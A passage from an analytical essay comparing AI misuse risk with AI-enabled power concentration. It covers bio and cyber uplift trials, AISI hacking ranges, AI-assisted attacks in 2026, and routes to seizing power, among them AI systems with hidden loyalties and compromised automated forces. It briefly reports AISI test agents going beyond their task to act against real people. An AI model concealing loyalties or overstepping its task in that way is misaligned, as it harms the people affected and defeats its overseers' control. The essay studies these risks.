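The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though 17 people are too few to prove that virologists in general forecast badly. The trial was large enough to refute the typical forecast. If people with AI had a 27 percent chance of completing the tasks, four or fewer of the 77 would succeed only about once in a million trials. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, so it is much stronger evidence against the effect that experts expected than against a smaller one.

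The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The survey counted accidents, so a leak from an ordinary research laboratory would qualify even if it involved no attacker and no AI. The estimates therefore cover more than bioterrorism with AI, which must be less likely than human-caused outbreaks in general.

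Before the results came out, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell by only a third, to 0.2 percent, even though AI users had succeeded about a fifth as often as the median forecaster expected.

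The forecasters' answers about imaginary future trials help to explain this. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the participants succeeded. It was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the AI group succeeded but still only 5 percent of the internet group, and 1.3 percent if half the participants succeeded. So a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk of an outbreak. The first two answers lie on a simple line:

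risk = 0.2 percent + 0.02 × success rate

This formula gives a risk of 1.2 percent for a success rate of 50 percent, close to the forecasters' 1.3 percent, and a risk of 0.2 percent for a success rate of zero. So the forecasters seem to have thought that, with 5 percent of novices succeeding, about two thirds of the risk came from other sources, such as accidents, governments and skilled attackers. This is a rough reading, because survey medians don't have to follow any formula, and a model that helped a quarter of novices succeed would probably help skilled attackers too.

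In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The 15 who best predicted the trial's results had a median estimate of 0.18 percent, not far below the median of 0.3 percent for the whole group. People who agree about what novices can do in a laboratory could still disagree about how many attackers there are, or how well governments would contain an outbreak.

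Estimates from different surveys are even further apart. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey put the chance of weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 percent on average, while an annual risk of 0.3 percent would add up to only about 1.5 percent over five years. The questions differ a lot, since Saeri and colleagues asked about a wider range of disasters. A few very high answers also raise an average more than a median. Nobody can say how much of the fourteenfold gap these differences explain, and another laboratory trial wouldn't settle it.

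Trials have measured some of the steps toward a biological catastrophe, but nobody has observed one made possible by AI. Estimates of its probability therefore rest on judgment, as do those for a decisive strategic advantage. This weakens the testability objection's contrast between a tested risk and an untested one. Anyone who gives power concentration less weight because the disaster itself is unobserved would have to do the same for biological misuse.

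A supporter of the objection can reply that one measured step is better than none, and the second survey supports this. The forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak were notably closer together once they knew the trial's results. However, they had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and people often move towards a group's opinion when they see it. Every forecaster saw both, so the survey can't show how much of the agreement came from the trial. The agreement also doesn't prove that the estimates became more accurate.

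The trial was probably more useful as a shared starting point. Before it, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do the work with only the internet, and now they have a figure of 6.6 percent to argue from. It also lets them say in advance how a new result would change their minds. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected a success rate with AI of about 7 percent in a repeat with 2026 models and 11 percent in 2030. If a repeat with current models found 25 percent instead, most of them would have to raise their estimates of the risk to be consistent with their earlier answers, even if they still disagreed about how high it was.

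## How long measurements of cyber uplift stay valid

Hacking tasks run on a computer, so repeating them with newer models can take less than a day, whereas repeating a biological trial requires recruiting more volunteers and running a laboratory for weeks. When the research organisation RAND repeated its hacking tests in 2026, it found that its own result from a few months earlier was a poor guide to what newer AI could do.

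### The RAND trial and the retest

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who aren't expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the resulting randomized trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Participants attempted challenges that formed three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a complete attack.

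For complete attacks, the differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

A trial of this size can easily miss gains like these. In an invented example, 15 of 40 novices finish with AI and 8 of 40 finish without it. The gap is about 18 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 points worse with AI to 37 points better.

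Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was significant. Safeguards also hindered the people using AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. In the Boston biology trial, by contrast, the researchers had switched the filters off.

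RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with two models publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total fees, whereas the trial's participants had had eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the person supervising did little except deal with frozen programs.

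Unlike the randomized trial, the retest had no volunteers or control group, so it did not measure uplift. It shows what an agent can do almost alone, and we have to infer that a novice with the agent could do the same. That inference looks fairly safe, because the supervisor contributed so little and almost nobody in the trial had finished the harder chains. But a novice would still have to install Claude Code, which RAND accepts some people would find daunting.

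The retest also changed two things at once. The newer models were better, and they could run commands themselves, whereas the trial's participants had used chatbots and typed the commands. RAND's comparison can't separate the two effects, though the distinction probably matters little to an attacker. In one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress another model had already made. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a danger to organisations that only partly clean up after an attack. It may also mean that one of the recorded times was shorter than it would have been on a fresh target.

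The trial remains good evidence about chatbots from 2025, but it was already a bad guide to what novices could do with AI when RAND published it on May 28, 2026, because the agents that could solve its hardest challenges had been available since at least April.

### How fast AI hacking ability is growing

One retest can't show how quickly such results usually go out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a more general measure. AISI records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of hacking tasks, then estimates the longest tasks that a model would complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, those were tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

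In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the leading models. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The revision matters a lot for planning. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Suppose the leading models can reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, and a worrying kind of attack would take an expert eight hours. The attack is three doublings away, or 24 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one. A company that timed its safeguards by the slower rate would finish them ten months late if the faster rate held.

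The trend is less exact than these figures suggest. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell from the tests how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per attempt, to keep results comparable over time, and this understates what the models can do. When AISI removes the limit, the models succeed so often that it can't calculate a figure.

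The general direction is much better supported. If any single model were left out, the February estimate would still be between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's similar measure for software tasks has been doubling about every 4.2 months.

AISI tests longer attacks with "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Finishing it requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. So a measurement can go out of date even without a new model, because developers keep improving existing ones.

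These networks had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

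GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The fastest run, which took the five hours in the title, cost about $50.

Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits AISI acknowledged. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had software that blocks suspicious programs, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The fictional company kept all its systems on its own premises, while most real organisations rely on cloud services. AISI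 didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so this wasn't an uplift trial either.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these limits. Alias Robotics, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the answer, reports that adding AI defenders to simulated networks cut the attackers' success rate from 100 percent to between 0 and 55 percent. That range is so wide that the result for one network does little to predict the result for another. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but warn that such tests cost much more to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

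Even the newest models fail some tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Given what happened to the RAND trial and Zero Energy, it would be unwise to plan on Elite scores staying at zero through 2027.

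Many attackers won't have immediate access to the best models with the safeguards off, but they can download models whose developers have published the weights and remove the safeguards themselves. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that such models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the lag holds, a downloadable model will match it at hacking between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps.

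Keeping measurements of cyber uplift current takes constant work, which can be interrupted. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened security, and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

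### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Whether attackers use these abilities is a separate question. Just Security describes an early case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. That group had state backing, but by autumn 2026 many more people were using such tools.

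On November 24, 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or buy illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent program is Artex, which uses a language model to plan and carry out an intrusion. Its original purpose was to let organisations test their own defences.

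JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November FBI alert that traces malicious use of Artex back to at least August. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The developer took the code down in October, but copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

On December 5, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which described a shift towards largely automated attacks. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) Since at least October, attackers had targeted organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner,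 2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting, and said the tools gave them "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. They also made attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

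The FBI seems to disagree, since it said in its November alert that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. The two agencies are probably making different comparisons. A tool may help a typical criminal hacker only a little and still greatly help somebody who couldn't hack at all. The FBI's statement fits what RAND's retest implied about novices, but it is an investigator's judgment, and nobody has measured how many of the new attackers are beginners. The "marked rise" isn't quantified either, and agencies that have recently started looking for signs of AI in attacks will find more of them, even if the attacks themselves increase more slowly.

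### More attacks and catastrophic attacks

One widely quoted statistic seems to show that little has changed. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, by the security firm VulnCheck, found the first evidence that attackers had exploited 495 software flaws in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4 percent of the number published, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. The rate was no higher for flaws that people had found with AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited 14 of those 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 percent. In mid-November the overall share was still about 1.4 percent, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

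If attackers use a steady share of published flaws, the number they use grows as fast as the number published. The 495 flaws used in the first half of the year were about 1.4 percent of those published, which implies a total of about 35,000. By mid-November the total had passed 100,000. If attackers had used 1.4 percent of those, that would be about 1,400 flaws, some 900 of them in the four and a half months after June. The monthly rate would have risen from about 80 to about 200. This calculation is rough because it relies on a rounded percentage that may lag behind events.

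Other counts also show a rise, but its size varies. The security group Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent (Hinton 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's security researchers put the growth in exploitation at almost 100 percent (Woollacott 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

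None of these figures measures the number of attacks. Criminals can use one flaw against a single victim or thousands. If they are mostly finding old mistakes, such as a password key somebody forgot to delete, attacks could multiply without affecting the statistics on new flaws. VulnCheck's 1.4 percent is therefore good evidence that attackers ignore most of the flaws AI is helping to uncover, but weak evidence against the rise that the NCSC reported.

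An increase in attacks also doesn't imply catastrophic ones, and none of the autumn's reports describes an AI-assisted attack close to a catastrophic scale. In one notable campaign in the FBI's November alert, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Even at $1,000 of harm per person, it would take about 1,500 such thefts to reach the $100 billion that counted as a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey. Widespread outages hit American computer systems in the weeks before the December warning, but Skinner reports that officials blamed technical problems for most of them.

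A rise in ordinary attacks could still make a catastrophe more likely, since each attempt is another chance for something to go badly wrong. The size of the increase depends on where attacks fail. If ten times as many people break into badly protected offices but none can get into a power station's control system, the risk of a long blackout barely changes. The NCSC's account suggests that most of the growth so far has been of this kind.

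AISI's ranges give more cause for concern. One of them, Cooling Tower, focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI reports that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range when first tested in April, but the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and a real disaster would also require an attacker who wanted to cause one and damage that engineers couldn't quickly repair. As with the biological trials, somebody has to judge how likely those other conditions are.

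### Planning for models that nobody has tested

A minister who saw RAND's trial results in January 2026 could reasonably have concluded that novices with AI were not yet a threat, but within three months that conclusion would have been wrong. New laws and better defences usually take longer than three months, so anyone deciding on them has to estimate what models will do a year or two from now. That estimate has to be extrapolated from the trial results, even if the trial was a good one.

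Positive results can also go out of date. A trial might show that a model helps people break into a certain kind of system, and a software update could then fix the vulnerability. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. If those defences mature, earlier tests could overstate the remaining danger.

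This weakens the testability objection. Its third premise, that researchers can measure misuse uplift on current models, is true, but decisions about misuse mostly concern later models that nobody can test yet. Both risks therefore require extrapolation, though to different degrees. Forecasting misuse requires a fairly short extrapolation from a measured trend, while forecasting a decisive strategic advantage requires extrapolating much further beyond anything observed.

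Supporters of the objection can reply that events quickly correct forecasts about misuse. AISI replaced its 8-month doubling time within three months and soon had evidence against the new figure. The first time it ran the Zero Energy test, it learned that the test was too easy. Some forecasts are also accurate. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that researchers in early 2025 predicted the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent in a year, which was largely right. Companies can also act on the corrections. After the safety tests behind its August warning about Astra, OpenAI delayed the model's release and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

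This reply works well when a forecast is precise enough to be proven wrong, but many official warnings are not that precise. USSC's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away* reports that in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models capable of devastating attacks were months away. Six months later, models could break into Zero Energy, a small network without defenders, but no devastating attack had occurred. The agencies could say they were right about capability, and a sceptic could say that breaking into such a network isn't devastating.

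The NCSC's forecasts have similar problems. On November 3 its head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported the marked rise but dated its start to September, so part of what it predicted had begun before the warning. In the headline of its *Cyber chief* announcement, the NCSC predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. That could come true very soon if stealing files from a water company's office counts as an attack, but it might not come true at all if only cutting off the water counts.

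Forecasts of a catastrophe are harder still to correct, even when they are precise. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 2 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. The chance of three months passing without one is then 99.5 percent by the first estimate and 97.4 percent by the second. Three months without an attack is therefore hardly evidence for either estimate over the other, and it would take decades without one to settle the matter if the risk stayed the same. Forecasts of what AI can do, and of how many attacks there will be, can be checked quickly, which is a good reason to trust them more than forecasts of a seizure of power. It is a much weaker reason to trust estimates of the chance that misuse will end in catastrophe.

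## Whether seizing power needs a decisive advantage, and whether AI could give one

The first premise of the testability objection is that power-concentration scenarios assume a decisive strategic advantage. Coups are a problem for this premise, since small groups have often taken over countries without better weapons than their opponents. According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana.

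### How small forces take over a state

Ten soldiers can't defeat an army, so they depend on the army not fighting. In the book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why armies often don't. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, summarises the argument in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Most soldiers don't want to kill their own countrymen, and if there is a struggle, they want to be on the winning side. They therefore defend the government or accept the new rulers depending on what they expect the rest of the army to do, even if most of them would prefer the other side.

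Suppose a commander gains 1 unit by defending a government that survives, loses 4 units by defending one that falls, and neither gains nor loses by standing aside. If the government's chance of surviving is p, defending it is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 80 percent. So if news lowers the commander's estimate from 90 percent to 70, the commander stands aside. If the other commanders have similar preferences and hear the same news, they do too, and the government falls even though none of them wanted it to.

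Plotters therefore try to make others expect the coup to succeed. A classic method is to take over the radio stations and announce that it already has. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes more believable.

The smallest coups are extreme cases, and about half of all attempts in those decades failed. A successful coup can also be short-lived. After 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, French troops restored him within days.

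Coups also almost never happen in mature democracies. Forethought notes that they mostly happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. Davidson says American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so a radio announcement would probably convince few of them. Plotters in such a country would need some extra capability, which AI might supply. Past coups show that plotters don't need a lead over the whole world, but not that AI like today's would be enough to overthrow a stable democracy.

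### Six routes to power

Forethought and 80,000 Hours describe many ways a small group might use AI to gain power. Most fall into six categories, which differ in what the AI has to do and whom the plotters have to overcome.

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | Whom the plotters need an advantage over | What they would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of automated forces | Replace soldiers | Other forces and officials in one country | One state |
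| Hidden loyalties | Conceal whom it really serves | Inspectors, then other forces in the country | One state |
| Gradual removal of checks | Watch people and do officials' work | Courts, legislature and opposition | One state |
| A privately built force | Design and make weapons with few workers | One state's army and police | One state |
| Overwhelming cognitive advantage | Outdo everyone else at strategy, persuasion and research | A country or the whole world | One state or the world |
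| Outgrowing the economy | Do most work and keep growth ahead of everyone else's | The rest of the country or the world | One state or the world |

Control of automated forces requires robots and drones that can replace soldiers, and an army that relies on them. It doesn't require a brilliant AI strategist. Davidson points out that if all the military robots obeyed the president personally, the president's plan would be obvious. The president could still gain this control openly, by arguing that machines should follow the commander-in-chief's orders as weapons always have. Davidson thinks even 10 percent of the robots could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

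Automation could also make some coups harder. Human soldiers often stand aside because they don't know what the others will do. A robot that would defend the legislature whatever the other robots did couldn't be bluffed into standing aside. The risk of a coup therefore depends a lot on what the machines do when a president and a court give conflicting orders. Lawmakers and the officials who buy the machines will decide that, and their decision matters whether or not the country leads its rivals in AI.

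Someone outside the chain of command could also try to hack the machines. They would need a large lead over the country's cyber defenders, because they would have to disable or take over many systems at once. The lead could be smaller if the machines had the same flaws, which Forethought says could happen if one company's AI designs most of them.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its owner while working for somebody else, such as the head of the company that made it. Researchers have already trained models to have hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as basic and easy to detect. To keep the loyalty hidden, the people plotting to seize power need an advantage over whoever inspects the system. A company far ahead of everyone else would find it easier to hide one, since no inspector would have equally good AI to check its systems.

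Davidson describes two serious obstacles for such a company. Somebody could test a stored copy of the model years later with a better method and discover the secret. Also, hundreds of specialised systems will probably control an army's weapons, rather than one general-purpose model, so the company's AI would have to compromise their designs without contractors or military reviewers noticing. A president who openly demands loyal machines faces neither obstacle, which is one reason to think this danger could come sooner from a government than a company.

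Elected leaders can also remove the checks on their power one at a time. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Forethought also lists Hungary and Poland among the relatively mature democracies where leaders have weakened these checks, though Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023. Stable democracies therefore seem more vulnerable to this gradual removal of checks than to military coups.

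AI could help such leaders because governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of some 16 million people. AI could do much of that work with far fewer people. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that leaders, elected or not, could use advanced surveillance and law enforcement against anyone who might challenge them. Loyal AI systems could also replace officials who might refuse an illegal order or report it to the press.

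Surveillance and internal security require much weaker AI than world domination does, though today's systems may still not be capable enough. A system that reads messages and picks out a leader's opponents doesn't have to outwit a foreign government or disable its missiles. The leader's country doesn't need to be ahead in AI either. If the United States and China had equally good systems, each government could still use them against its own citizens.

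A privately built force would require much more. Creating an army today takes many people a long time, so governments notice. Forethought imagines a company whose AI designs weapons and whose automated factories make them, so few workers could warn anyone. The company would need an advantage over only one state, but if that state were the United States, the company would have to overcome the world's most powerful armed forces. That would take something close to a decisive strategic advantage, though a surprise attack that paralysed the government for a few days might require less.

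Overwhelming cognitive advantage means having so much skilled AI labour that its owner can overpower a country or even the rest of the world. Forethought estimates the possible size of such a workforce. It expects the largest AI company in 2030 to have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run

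10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies, or 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

Each copy could work about five times as many hours a year as a person, so the workforce would equal between 5 million and 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. At the low end, the company would have a quarter as many researchers as the rest of humanity, which would make it very powerful but might not let it dominate anyone. At the high end, it would have 2,500 times as many. Forethought considers the high end more plausible, but the calculation leaves out the AI workers that rival companies would have.

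In the last route, a country or company grows until it owns nearly everything, perhaps without breaking any law. Suppose it starts with half the world's output and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 10 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's then rises by about 18 percent a year (1.3 ÷ 1.1), and it reaches 99 percent of the total in about 27 years. If it doubled its output every year, it would take about eight years. Other countries would have to fail to copy its technology throughout that time. 80,000 Hours adds that the leader would have to start with more than half of world output, accept losses from giving up trade, and not worry that one of its own factions might later do the same to the others. No country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's income.

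### How a small lead could become decisive

In a LessWrong post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates two claims about world domination through AI. One is that some possible AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage. The other is that the United States could obtain such AI soon, in the world as it is. The first is hard to refute because it sets no limit on how advanced the AI may be. Anyone deciding how much to worry over the next few years needs to assess the second.

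The essay series *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case that AI could give a decisive advantage. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that AI far beyond human ability will bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that, after a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". With such a lead, one side might have AI far above the human level while the other's was still roughly at that level.

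A forecast by Davidson, which the Forethought report cites, shows how this could happen. He gives a 40 percent chance that better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. If that happened, a company that reached that point four months before its rival would be three years ahead in capability when the rival reached it, about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

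But the gap might soon close. Suppose the leader's progress returns to its usual speed after the four months, while the rival goes through the same acceleration. Four months later, the rival will be only four months of ordinary progress behind, as it was at the beginning. The leader therefore has a few months to make its lead last, for instance by buying up chips, persuading the government to restrict competitors, or sabotaging their work. If the rival steals the leader's model after one month, the largest lead shrinks from three years to about one.

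*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also considers it possible that a small early lead would compound into a much larger one. That depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose each one takes twice as much research as the last. If each also makes research three times as fast, the next one takes two thirds as long and progress accelerates. If each makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the next one takes a third longer and the explosion fizzles out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this a key uncertainty. It also argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country with today's systems but not over one only slightly behind. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

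The same paper gives a reason to expect leaks. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, only the top level can withstand the most determined attacks by powerful states. Most observers place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take much longer than a few months. Better security would protect a lead, but it could also help a small group inside the leading company keep the company's best AI to itself.

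Pimpale, reviewing criticisms of the idea, notes that physical work could also slow the leader. Suppose a new weapon normally takes four years to design and six years to test and manufacture. If AI made the design work 100 times as fast, the project would still take just over six years. To finish within a year, the leader would also need to test and manufacture the weapon more than six times as fast. Physical work matters less if the advantage consists of software, or if robots can build factories very quickly.

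RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes two views of an economic lead from AI. One is that rivals will invest and imitate until they catch up, and the other is that AI could let its first owner make its lead permanent. The report says both sides often rely on intuition and lack a common way to tell a temporary gain from a self-reinforcing one. Past technologies usually spread, which favours the first view, but none of them could do the research needed to develop its successor.

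### The nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and both sides of the argument can cite it as a precedent.

It shows that one country can suddenly get a weapon that nobody else has, and that the monopoly could have mattered much more under other leaders. The United States remained much better able to deliver a nuclear attack for some years after 1949. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, and Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." That is a moral and practical objection to the deaths the bombs would cause. A more ruthless leader might have ignored it, and even a scrupulous leader might find it less persuasive if AI could disarm a rival without killing millions of people.

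The monopoly also shows how quickly a lead can disappear. Soviet spies had passed on information about the American bomb, and the Soviet programme caught up in four years. The monopoly didn't let the United States dictate events even while it lasted. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when it had no bomb. The United States had only a few dozen bombs at the time, so a physical bottleneck limited even this revolutionary weapon.

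In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. He infers that even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not let its owner win everyday international disputes, let alone rule the world. He adds that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength. Mateusz makes a similar point about those wars and Vietnam.

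These examples may understate what a government with advanced AI could do. An occupying army needs local people to run offices, police the streets and keep the economy going, and they can refuse. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because of widespread dissatisfaction. If machines could do the work a government needs from its people, a refusal to cooperate would matter less. The failures are therefore better evidence about military superiority alone than about superiority combined with an automated workforce.

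What the nuclear monopoly implies for AI depends on what whoever was ahead could do before rivals caught up. Under Pimpale's definition, the United States lacked a decisive advantage because its leaders weren't willing to make the sacrifices they expected stopping the Soviet programme to require. A four-year lead in AI could also fall short, or it could be decisive if it offered a way to stop rivals with fewer sacrifices.

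### Surviving nuclear forces

Several of today's possible rivals already have nuclear weapons, which makes domination harder than it was in 1945. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that AI could give someone a decisive military advantage only by undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. According to Pimpale, such a threat works only if leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough weapons survive the first attack, and the attacker cares about the damage. A decisive advantage would have to remove at least one of these conditions.

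Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and missile defences to remove the second. The difficulty is that an attack has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attack destroys each of them with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. On average three warheads survive, and the chance that none does is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

If missile defences also stop 90 percent of the survivors, each of the 300 warheads has only one chance in a thousand of getting through, and the chance that none does is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. Even an attacker this capable would have about one chance in four of suffering a nuclear strike. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A single flaw could disable the whole command system and prevent every launch, or an unknown type of submarine could survive the attack entirely.

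Weisiger doubts that AI would change this. He argues that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, and that even a superhuman hacker has no reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to any network. He also expects opponents to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and simple netting against drones. This is a good argument that a modest lead wouldn't be decisive, but it is less convincing for the far larger lead that Aschenbrenner imagines, because the two armies in Ukraine have roughly comparable technology.

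Military researchers haven't settled whether AI could give a decisive advantage. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance, which points towards power concentration, or mainly spread destructive power to more people, which points towards misuse. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and colleagues at RAND, examines how AI could affect the competitions between hiding and finding, quantity and quality, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and defence. According to a summary of that work, research on how AI will change warfare is still at an early stage.

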